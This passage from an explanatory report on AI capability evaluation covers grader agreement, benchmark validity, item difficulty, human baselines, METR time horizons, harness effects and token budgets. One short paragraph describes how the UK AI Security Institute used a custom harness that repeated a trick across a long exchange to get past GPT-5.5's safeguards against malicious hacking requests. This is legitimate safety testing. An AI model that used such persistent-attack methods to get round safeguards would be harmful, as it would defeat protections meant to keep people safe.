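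Suppose two graders each mark 100 answers per test as acceptable or not. On each of two tests, they agree on 90 answers and disagree on 10, and each grader is the more generous one in five of the disagreements. Cohen's kappa corrects the 90% agreement rate for the agreement expected by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the chance agreement, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

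| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the answer | 45 | 85 |
| Both reject it | 45 | 5 |
| Only one accepts it | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

On Test B, each grader accepts 90 answers. Two people who accepted 90% of answers at random would both accept 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time. The real graders agreed only slightly more often. On Test A, where each grader accepts half the answers, 90% agreement is much more impressive because random grading would produce only 50%.

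Evaluators also have to report how they settled disagreements between graders. On Test B, the model scores 85% if both graders must accept an answer and 95% if one is enough. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, three graders disagree on 23% of the questions, discuss each of these for 15 minutes, and drop the 7% of answers on which they still cannot agree. This is careful, but if the dropped answers came mostly from the hardest questions, the remaining test is easier than the original.

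Many evaluators use a second model as the grader because experts are slow and expensive. If so, the report should name the model and its version, describe any extra training or tools, and give the prompt, or at least a redacted one. The choice of grader matters partly because models can recognise answers from their own family and mark them more generously. A model's marks also vary from run to run, so the imaginary developer collects five marks for each answer and takes the median.

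The most important fact about a model grader is how well it agrees with people. In the specimen, three microbiologists mark a random 192 of 1,920 answers, and their marks have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the model's. That is a good start, but a rank correlation shows only whether the two put the answers in a similar order. A model grader that gave every answer one point too many would correlate perfectly with the experts and could still push a score over the 60% line. One more sentence giving the average mark from each would reveal the problem.

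Readers needed these figures for one test in Anthropic's report, "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote its 33 questions, and outside experts marked the answers with a separate guide for each question. To reach the threshold, a model had to match or exceed human experts on 27 questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 17 better than the experts, one fewer than two older Claude models. Anthropic warned that the test had "low scoring reliability due to human grading".

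The warning was candid, but Anthropic did not give an agreement figure. Marking errors would have had to change the result on ten questions, all in the same direction, to bring the model to the threshold. That seems unlikely, but outsiders cannot estimate how unlikely. The wording is also slightly inconsistent, because the threshold includes ties with the experts while the score counts only questions on which the model did better. If there were ties, the number to compare with the threshold was higher than 17. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic just phrased this loosely.

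### One example item

The larger problem with the 33 questions is that readers do not know what kind of questions they are. Anthropic said they test knowledge of biological weapons and of specific steps in making them, but gave no example. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* uses this test as a case study and reports that it was unclear whether the model had to retrieve facts or to reason and plan, whether the instructions were precise or open-ended, and whether a good answer was a general summary or a detailed technical one.

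It is unclear whether the questions test recall or planning, and this affects how worrying the score is. If they test recall, 17 out of 33 means the model beats experts at remembering facts on about half of the questions, and an attacker might get much of the same help from a library. If they test planning, the model beats people with doctorates in the field at working out what to do on about half of the problems. That would be far more serious, even though the model is below the threshold in both cases.

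One example would have done much to settle this, because it would have shown the length of the question, the form of the answer and the kind of thinking involved, which are all hard to describe. The example should also be typical. McCaslin and colleagues want the report to say whether it is representative in difficulty and relevance, since an unusually easy or alarming one would mislead readers about the other 32.

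An evaluator can black out the dangerous parts of a task and still show how complex it is. The specimen question asks for a laboratory protocol with four required parts, with the pathogen's name removed. The sample answer consists mainly of labels describing what the evaluator removed, which was four protocol steps (about 600 words) and three containment procedures (about 450 words). A note places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see that the test requires a long technical plan without learning anything they could use in a laboratory.

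If even this is too sensitive, ISED suggests synthetic examples, which the evaluator writes to publish and never uses in the test. These are safer but weaker, because readers have to trust the evaluator that the real questions are similar. Contamination is a smaller concern here, because releasing one of 33 questions exposes about 3% of the test, and the developer could leave that question out of future scores.

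Anthropic said that some of its thresholds and results were too sensitive to publish, and that it had shared the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Sensitivity is a good reason to withhold the 33 questions as a set, but a weaker reason to withhold a redacted version of one of them, since OpenAI had published a redacted question from its own biology tests in 2024.

### Whether the test measures what its name promises

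An evaluator could report all of this and still have a test that measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. Anthropic found a failure of construct validity in a set of computational biology tasks meant to measure long chains of reasoning with specialist software. Models could get very high scores on some of the tasks by finding the answer in the scientific literature or recalling it from training.

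In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the builders of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the builders claimed to measure, which tasks they used, how they scored them and what they concluded.

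Reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, the builders took all their items from whatever data were easy to get, and in another 27.0% they took some items that way. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

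These percentages are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and on the 46 that two people reviewed independently, agreement averaged 0.52 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, which is moderate. The review covers only benchmarks from peer-reviewed conferences, so, as Bean and colleagues point out, it misses tests that companies build and release without peer review. Many of the tests behind safety claims were released this way. The review does not show whether these tests are better or worse, though there is no obvious reason to expect them to be better.

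Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability, its limits and its parts | The builders defined it clearly but did not separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Slips in arithmetic can spoil sound reasoning; the builders gave their own model a calculator, but it is not part of the benchmark |
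| Choose items that represent the whole task | The writers started from varied prompts and people checked the results; reworded versions of the questions would help |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All the items were new, so the problem does not arise |
| Prepare for contamination | There is no held-out set, and models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | The set is large, and the builders reported several runs with standard deviations |
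| Analyse the errors | The builders did not, though later researchers did and used the results to improve models |
| Justify the test's validity | The builders explained how it improves on older sets, but not how it relates to logical reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that presenting its score as a measure of "logical reasoning" requires more clarity. The equivalent stretch for a dangerous-capability test would be to present a score on questions about virology protocols as a measure of whether a model can help a novice make a virus.

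Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks by reading the papers about them, while Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used models' scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Two tests of the same ability should rank models more similarly than two tests of different abilities.

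Desai and colleagues found that the concept a benchmark was named for often did not predict which other benchmarks ranked models similarly. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as tests of each kind agreed among themselves, so the two names may not refer to separable abilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Sharing a score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. When the researchers divided the formats into those that used a model as the grader and all the others, sharing a concept no longer predicted similar rankings. This is another reason to identify the grader in a report, since a benchmark may partly measure how closely models' answers match what its grader tends to score highly.

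Their clearest case is the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and the accuracy score correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. Companies often report this score as their only bias result for new models.

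Weak agreement does not always mean that a test is bad. Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks under broad labels, and "bias" may cover several unrelated things. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises a strong model's scores on almost everything and makes different tests look alike. A developer could still run the same check on a private virology test without revealing any questions, because the calculation needs only the scores of several models. If the test ranked the models exactly as a general science exam does, the developer would have to explain why it regards the result as evidence about laboratory troubleshooting in particular.

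## Showing how difficult the test is

A test can measure the right ability and still be far too easy or far too hard for the models that take it. The percentage of correct answers does not show which, because it depends on the questions as much as on the model. Exam designers separate the two with item response theory, a family of statistical models that place each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty on a single scale. In the simplest one, the chance *P* of a correct answer is

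*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly when its ability equals the item's difficulty. A model of ability 1 should answer about 88% of items of difficulty −1 correctly, but only 27% of items of difficulty 2, and a developer could truthfully report either number. The invented 62% on a private troubleshooting test could come from a model of ability 0 on items of difficulty −0.5, or from a much stronger model, of ability 3, on items of difficulty 2.5.

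### Estimating difficulty from results

To estimate difficulty, an evaluator needs a record of which test-takers got which items right. One model's results are not enough, because a wrong answer can come from a weak model or a hard item. With many test-takers of varied ability, software can estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record. An item that only the strongest models answer correctly then gets a high difficulty estimate.

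Ability and difficulty values are relative. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every *P* unchanged, so the evaluator has to choose a zero point, such as the ability of a well-known older model. Two tests with no items in common can share a scale only if some of the same models have taken both.

The formula does not account for guessing. If the items had four options and the model of ability 1 picked at random whenever it did not know the answer, it would get about 45% on the harder items instead of 27%. The formula also assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally well, though strong models may fail a badly worded item as often as weak ones do. Finally, it gives each model only one ability, which does not fit Claude Opus 4's particular weakness with scientific figures.

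More elaborate versions add a guessing rate or a slope for each item, but they need more data, and evaluators usually have far fewer models than items. If every model fails an item, evaluators can tell that it is hard for all of them, but they can't estimate how hard with any version. In a test of dangerous capabilities, these items may matter most.

An average difficulty is not enough either, because the spread matters. The table compares two invented tests with an average difficulty of 0. Every item in one test has difficulty 0, while the other test has half its items at −3 and half at 3.

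| Ability of the model | Score when all items have difficulty 0 | Score when half are at −3 and half at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 87% |

The first test separates a model of ability 0 from one of ability 1 much better than the second test does, with a gap of 23 points compared with 5. Between models of ability 3 and 4, the gap is only 3 points on the first test and 12 on the second. For these stronger models, the first test is close to saturation, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates models. Readers can predict where this will happen if they know how many items fall at each level of difficulty.

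The evaluator should also report the highest score anyone could get. This ceiling may be below 100%, because correct answers are marked wrong on items with faulty answer keys, and a score of 90% means something different if the ceiling is 92%. One way to support a claimed ceiling is to show that somebody has solved every item.

### Comparing the model with people

In April 2026, SecureBio, which built the Virology Capabilities Test, ran it on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The model scored 52% on the 322 questions, higher than every human expert who had taken the test, though 52% would be a poor mark in most university exams.

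A comparison with human scores is only as informative as the description of the people who took the test. McCaslin and colleagues, drawing on recommendations for human baselines by Wei and colleagues (2025), complain that model reports describe scores as "above human average" with no information on how expert the humans were. STREAM asks for a description of the people and how the evaluator recruited them, their scores, the differences between their test and the model's, and what the evaluator did to get their best performance. In practice, the last two points cover pay, time limits, tools and whether everyone answered the same items.

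How long a task takes people can depend on how well they know the code. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues, most of whom worked at METR, compared two groups of skilled programmers. Staff who maintained a piece of METR's software fixed faults in it 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A report could describe either person as a professional software engineer, but a model that needed half an hour for that repair would be slower than the maintainer and faster than the contractor.

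Pay affects how hard people try. METR gave its contractors bonuses for completing tasks and for being faster than others. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this led some of them to guess or give up early so they could move on to tasks that seemed likely to earn them more. The contractors could spend up to eight hours on a task, but their success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low. A developer who used it as a baseline could announce that its model had overtaken professionals, even though the bonuses had given those professionals a reason to quit early.

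AI tools can bias a human baseline in the other direction, making the model look weaker. On RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks that METR and Anthropic scored so differently, the human participants had eight hours and could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than unaided people would get. On its other long tasks, METR excluded attempts in which people had used AI tools against the rules, and it recorded screens and sound to detect such use.

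It is easy to overlook how many people took a test and which questions they answered. SecureBio notes that its experts often answered only some of the questions. On its test of very rare biological knowledge, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered just two questions. If experts answered different questions, an evaluator should compare each expert's score with the model's score on the same questions, since some experts may have had easier ones.

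The same problem arises when comparing models if one of them refuses to answer questions. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test about especially dangerous pathogens, but its score counted only the questions it answered, and it refused more than 90% of the test. Nobody can tell from this whether Opus 4 was better or the questions it answered were easier.

Human baselines can also stop being useful for comparing models while the test is still hard for them. GPT-5.5 was the second model to beat all the experts on the virology test, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparing the two models with those experts no longer distinguishes them, even though both still get many questions wrong.

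### Two biology results that read differently with more context

An easier way to show a test's difficulty is to report how weaker or older models score on it. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its results on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, and the new model did somewhat better on each. This shows that Gemini was improving, but not whether the earlier models were already performing at an expert level or doing very badly. Older scores are more useful when readers know from experience what the older model could do. If a model that was little use in a laboratory already scored 80%, the test is probably easy.

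*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added human experts' scores from published research on the same tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Its scores were a modest improvement on the previous Gemini's, but they were also at about expert level.

In the virology part of that comparison, Gemini had to choose a single answer, while the experts had taken a harder version that required them to identify every correct option. The experts would probably have done better in Gemini's format, so the comparison favors Gemini. The question sets also differed slightly, because Google DeepMind had used an early variant of the test. But Gemini was above the experts or close to them on the other five tests, so the main conclusion holds without the virology result.

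The format mattered more in OpenAI's report on o3. In the single-answer format of the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in the multiple-response format, which it recommends, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the single-answer scores would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at virology.

The one-parameter formula cannot represent these results, because it implies that two models with the same score on one test have the same ability and should score the same on any other. The easier format may have been saturated, as the review of the reports suggests. That would be surprising with 41% of the answers still wrong, unless most of the remaining questions were unusually hard or faulty. Chance may also have hidden a small difference, since a score of 59% on about 300 questions can easily be three points too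 high or too low. The two formats may test partly different skills, because a model can choose the best option without knowing whether the others are also true.

A strict format can also magnify a small improvement. Suppose each question has five options, and a model must judge all five correctly, with independent judgements. A model that judges 81% of options correctly will get 35% of the questions right (0.81⁵), and one that judges 85% correctly will get 44% (0.85⁵). These accuracies are invented, but they reproduce the real scores, so o3's nine-point gain could come from a gain of only four points on individual options. Neither format is the true measure of progress. OpenAI said it used the single-answer format, but readers also needed to know that this was easier than the recommended format, and by how much.

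### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR instead times people on its tasks and treats the time a task takes them as its difficulty. This puts very different tasks on one scale, in units readers already understand. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts.

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. In a task that took 56 minutes, people worked out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then wrote a program to do it. In one that took eight hours, they sped up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip.

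For most of the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and gave them the same environment as the AI agents. It then took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to the occasional very slow attempt, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted the models' results better.

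METR set human times differently for the shortest and longest tasks than for the rest. Its own employees did the shortest tasks in a special web application, because the usual setup added seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt. For RE-Bench, METR set the human time at eight hours and used the average score people reached in about that time as the pass mark for models.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded every attempt as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

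*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time people take to do the task, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. Each model has its own slope, *β*, which sets how steeply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the earlier formula with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty, plus the slope. Because the difficulties are based on human times, METR can calculate one model's horizon without other models' results.

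Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If the ratio is five, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete 80% of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time, on average, on tasks that take people two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes current results, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Human time predicts a model's average result much better than its result on any particular task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, METR examined its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always completed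 about a third of these tasks, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The weak points that METR discloses

The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. When METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 and had estimated the rest. In the earlier collection, it had measured times for six of the 14.

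The amount of skilled work required is a likely reason that 26 tasks remain unmeasured. If METR wanted three successful attempts at each task and half of all attempts failed, it would need 156 attempts. At eight hours each, the minimum for these tasks, they would take about 1,250 hours, or about half of the 2,529 hours that Kwa and colleagues collected for their whole study.

METR counts only successful attempts when it measures how long a task takes people. This tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest are more likely to give up. Kwa and colleagues expect this to make models look worse, and to matter most for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. But METR's contractors had little background for each task, so METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert doing similar work in their normal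 job would need, which makes models look better. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new employee or a freelancer.

In a small experiment with METR's own software, contractors' times predicted the models' success much better than maintainers' times did. The maintainers' simplest job, writing comments in ten files, took them less than five minutes. A contractor needed 93 minutes for it, and the models failed in all of about 30 attempts. However, the comparison covered only five issues, and all the models were from 2024.

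The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. After changing its set of tasks in January, METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and cut its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time for horizons fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the changes in its estimates for individual models mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. Readers could see how much depended on the tasks only because METR published old and new estimates for the same models.

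### What critics and reanalysts have found

Nathan Witkin, one of METR's harshest critics, objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the timings come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of the researchers' peers. He is right that there are few timings per task. Kwa and colleagues timed 286 successful attempts at about a hundred of the longer tasks, or roughly three per task. Most of the professionals they timed had also attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

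But unusually capable people finish tasks faster, so a bias towards them would make the models' horizons too short compared with horizons based on an average engineer's times. Witkin's point about realism is harder to answer. Kwa and colleagues themselves list several ways the tasks differ from real work, such as being scored automatically and involving no other people or agents, and they found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

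A more basic objection is that human time may be the wrong measure of difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's problems but thinks it is a mistake to characterise their difficulty by how long an expert takes. OpenAI's measurements of its own agents partly support this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight hours, so longer tasks were harder. But success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Part of this gap may come from length, if monitoring tasks tend to be short.

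METR keeps most of its tasks private but publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can test its premise that tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and compared these estimates with the human times. Among tasks that took humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

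The flat stretch may exist partly because people spend time on things other than the problem. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The flat stretch makes some past progress look less impressive, because most of the climb from about four minutes for the versions of GPT-4 to about 39 minutes for o1 was across the range where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Fithian doesn't recommend abandoning time horizons, but he wants evaluators to publish plots that show how well human time tracks difficulty, especially when they add longer tasks.

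In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the uncertainty in the human times, accounting for the small number of attempts, the failures and the estimated times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons changed much more. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or unusually slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. AI wrote almost all the code for this analysis, so the results deserve some caution until someone else repeats it.

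The result makes sense, because an error that affects all tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor and doesn't affect the growth rate. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks and therefore the progress of the newest models. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the published data and has asked METR for more. A developer that publishes human times could let outsiders test for this bias by also recording, without names, which person attempted which task.

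### When models reach the top of the scale

To place a model on METR's scale, evaluators need some tasks that it can do and some that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could do some of the hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that this made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR's central estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours.

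The interval is lopsided because the upper limit depends on the model's failures, and there were too few of them. Cotra (2026) also points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has mostly estimated the human times for the longest tasks. Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally and describes the test as nearly saturated. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A reader who saw only the central estimates would think that the best horizon had doubled in the two months since GPT-5.2, and would not know that the test had become too easy to show whether it had.

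The remedy is to add harder tasks. METR did so in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes an appendix on how they estimated difficulty and collected human baselines. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR estimates some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and that others are more open-ended. Longer tasks raise the test's ceiling, but they also make the scale depend more on estimates, because timing people on them costs so much.

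A different problem with open-ended tasks is that every model may fail. In one such task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. That is good evidence that the task is hard for current models. But if every model scores zero, the test can't distinguish between them any more than if they all scored 100%, and the scores don't show how close any model came to succeeding.

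## Reporting how the model was run

Even when readers know how hard a test is, they cannot interpret a score without knowing how the evaluator ran the model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran both models in the same plain harness, and Claude scored higher, with 56.7% to GPT-5.4's 50.5%. The Center also made some fixes before its runs, so the harness may not explain the whole change. A reader who saw only one pair of scores would have had no reason to doubt the ranking.

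### What to disclose

The table lists the details that readers need. Budgets are usually in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Detail | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which version took the test, and whether it is the one the developer released |
| Reasoning setting | The effort level, and any limit on reasoning |
| Safeguards | Which filters and refusal training were active, whether the evaluator used a version that does not refuse, and how hard it tried to get past the safeguards |
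| Prompts and tools | The instructions, the tools and any internet access |
| Harness | Its name and version, and how it handles long tasks and failed steps |
| Attempts | The number per item, how the evaluator combined them, and whether the model learned if an answer was right |
| Budget | The limits on tokens and time, and what the runs cost |
| Dropped items | How many, why, and how far they could have changed the score |

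A developer may test several versions of a model during training but not the one it releases. In that case, McCaslin and colleagues ask it to estimate how much the tested and released versions differ in capability. They would also like results with and without safeguards. Removing safeguards should show what an attacker could get from the model, but it does not always raise the score. On two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without, possibly because the extra training that stops a model from refusing also makes it slightly worse at other things.

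An evaluator should also check that the model received the settings listed in the report. When Epoch AI ran one of OpenAI's open models through an intermediary, the reasoning effort setting never reached one of the companies hosting the model. The model performed the same at all three effort levels, and an evaluator unaware of the fault could have concluded that reasoning effort made no difference.

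Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is a good example of disclosure. In the benchmark, a model has to repair 500 real faults in public Python software. Epoch AI drops 16 of them because they do not run reliably on its systems. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every other problem and none of the 16, but expects a far smaller effect because models had already solved 11 of them elsewhere. It also publishes its prompt, tools, token limits and a dated log of changes. In February 2026 it upgraded the harness, the test environment and the token limits, and scores rose significantly. Without the log, readers could have mistaken the increase for progress in the models. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark itself "Flawed".

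Developers' own reports have been less complete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that none of the three reports it examined from spring 2025 gave full details of elicitation for any test, though the reports were chosen for being among the most detailed.

### Three claims and the setup each needs

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI matches a different setup to each of its three kinds of claim.

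To support a claim about the most a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use, and explain why that setup is realistic for such a user. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which condenses earlier parts of a task so that the model can keep working when its memory would otherwise be full.

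To compare models, an evaluator should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, and either one harness or a small set chosen in advance. An evaluator who runs each model in the harness that suits it best should state that the results compare whole systems, each made up of a model and its harness. Both rankings of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could be correct, because the Center for AI Safety compared the models under shared conditions, while each company reported its own system's results.

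To test a claim about safeguards, the evaluator should mount the strongest attack that the relevant attacker could manage on a stated budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with GPT-5.5. Its experts used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build a harness that repeated the same trick throughout a long exchange. The trick got forbidden answers across the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied. If AISI had tried only simple prompts, it could have shown only that the safeguards resist those. OpenAI adds that testing with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

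OpenAI has a stake in this advice because it sells models that evaluators test. It asks evaluators to run its models in Codex at a minimum, and suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing programming agents. In the Center for AI Safety's runs, GPT-5.4 scored 4.2 points higher in Codex than in the plain harness. Comparing every company's models in Codex might favour OpenAI, since developers tune their models for some harnesses more than others. The advice to draw out a model's best performance is easier to trust because it is partly against OpenAI's interest: it makes dangerous abilities more visible, although it also produces higher scores for the company to advertise.

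### How much the harness changes the score

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. Epoch AI considers that the choice of harness affects such scores more than any other choice evaluators make in setting up the test.

Weaker models seem to depend more on the harness. On SWE-Bench Pro, the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 scored 12.4 and 14.7 points higher in Codex than in a plain harness, about three times the full model's gain. The smallest version was 13 points behind the full model in the plain harness but less than three points behind in Codex. Depending on the harness, an evaluator could honestly report that the small model is much worse at programming than the full model or that it is nearly as good.

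A model can also fail in a harness for reasons that have little to do with the ability under test. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives a score of 33% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 in Epoch AI's setup, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with another harness. Some models in Epoch AI's runs often could not call the tools correctly, and each such failure counted as a failed problem.

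Scores on simple quizzes depend much less on the setup. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the amount of randomness for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. This range does not show that the settings mattered, because the test has only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw similar variation with the same setup.

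Several companies may offer the same open model over the internet, and an outsider who reruns a test may get a different score depending on which service they use. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI chart in which GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some services and below 40% through others. Some services cut answers short or returned errors, and Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in this experiment. Evaluators should name the service they used and state how they scored technical failures.

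### How much the budget changes the score

AISI has tested models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks in many steps. According to OpenAI's playbook, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI does not say whether the 59% is in percentage points or a relative improvement. When AISI later tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it reported how many runs it had made at each budget. For several comparison models, it averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so readers could see that the results at the largest budgets were less certain.

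Using more tokens helps more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. The models could submit more than one answer to each item, and an item counted as solved if any answer was right.

| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
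|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains in programming and computer tasks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, however, even multiplying the budget by more than 600 made almost no difference. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

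A small token budget limits models most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take to do it. One of AISI's cyber ranges would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Time horizons therefore also depend on the token budget. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the best models' horizon at 80% reliability was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the estimated trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with that budget. A forecaster who relied on results from the small budget would have underestimated both the models' abilities and how fast they were improving.

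### Repeated attempts and the cost of a success

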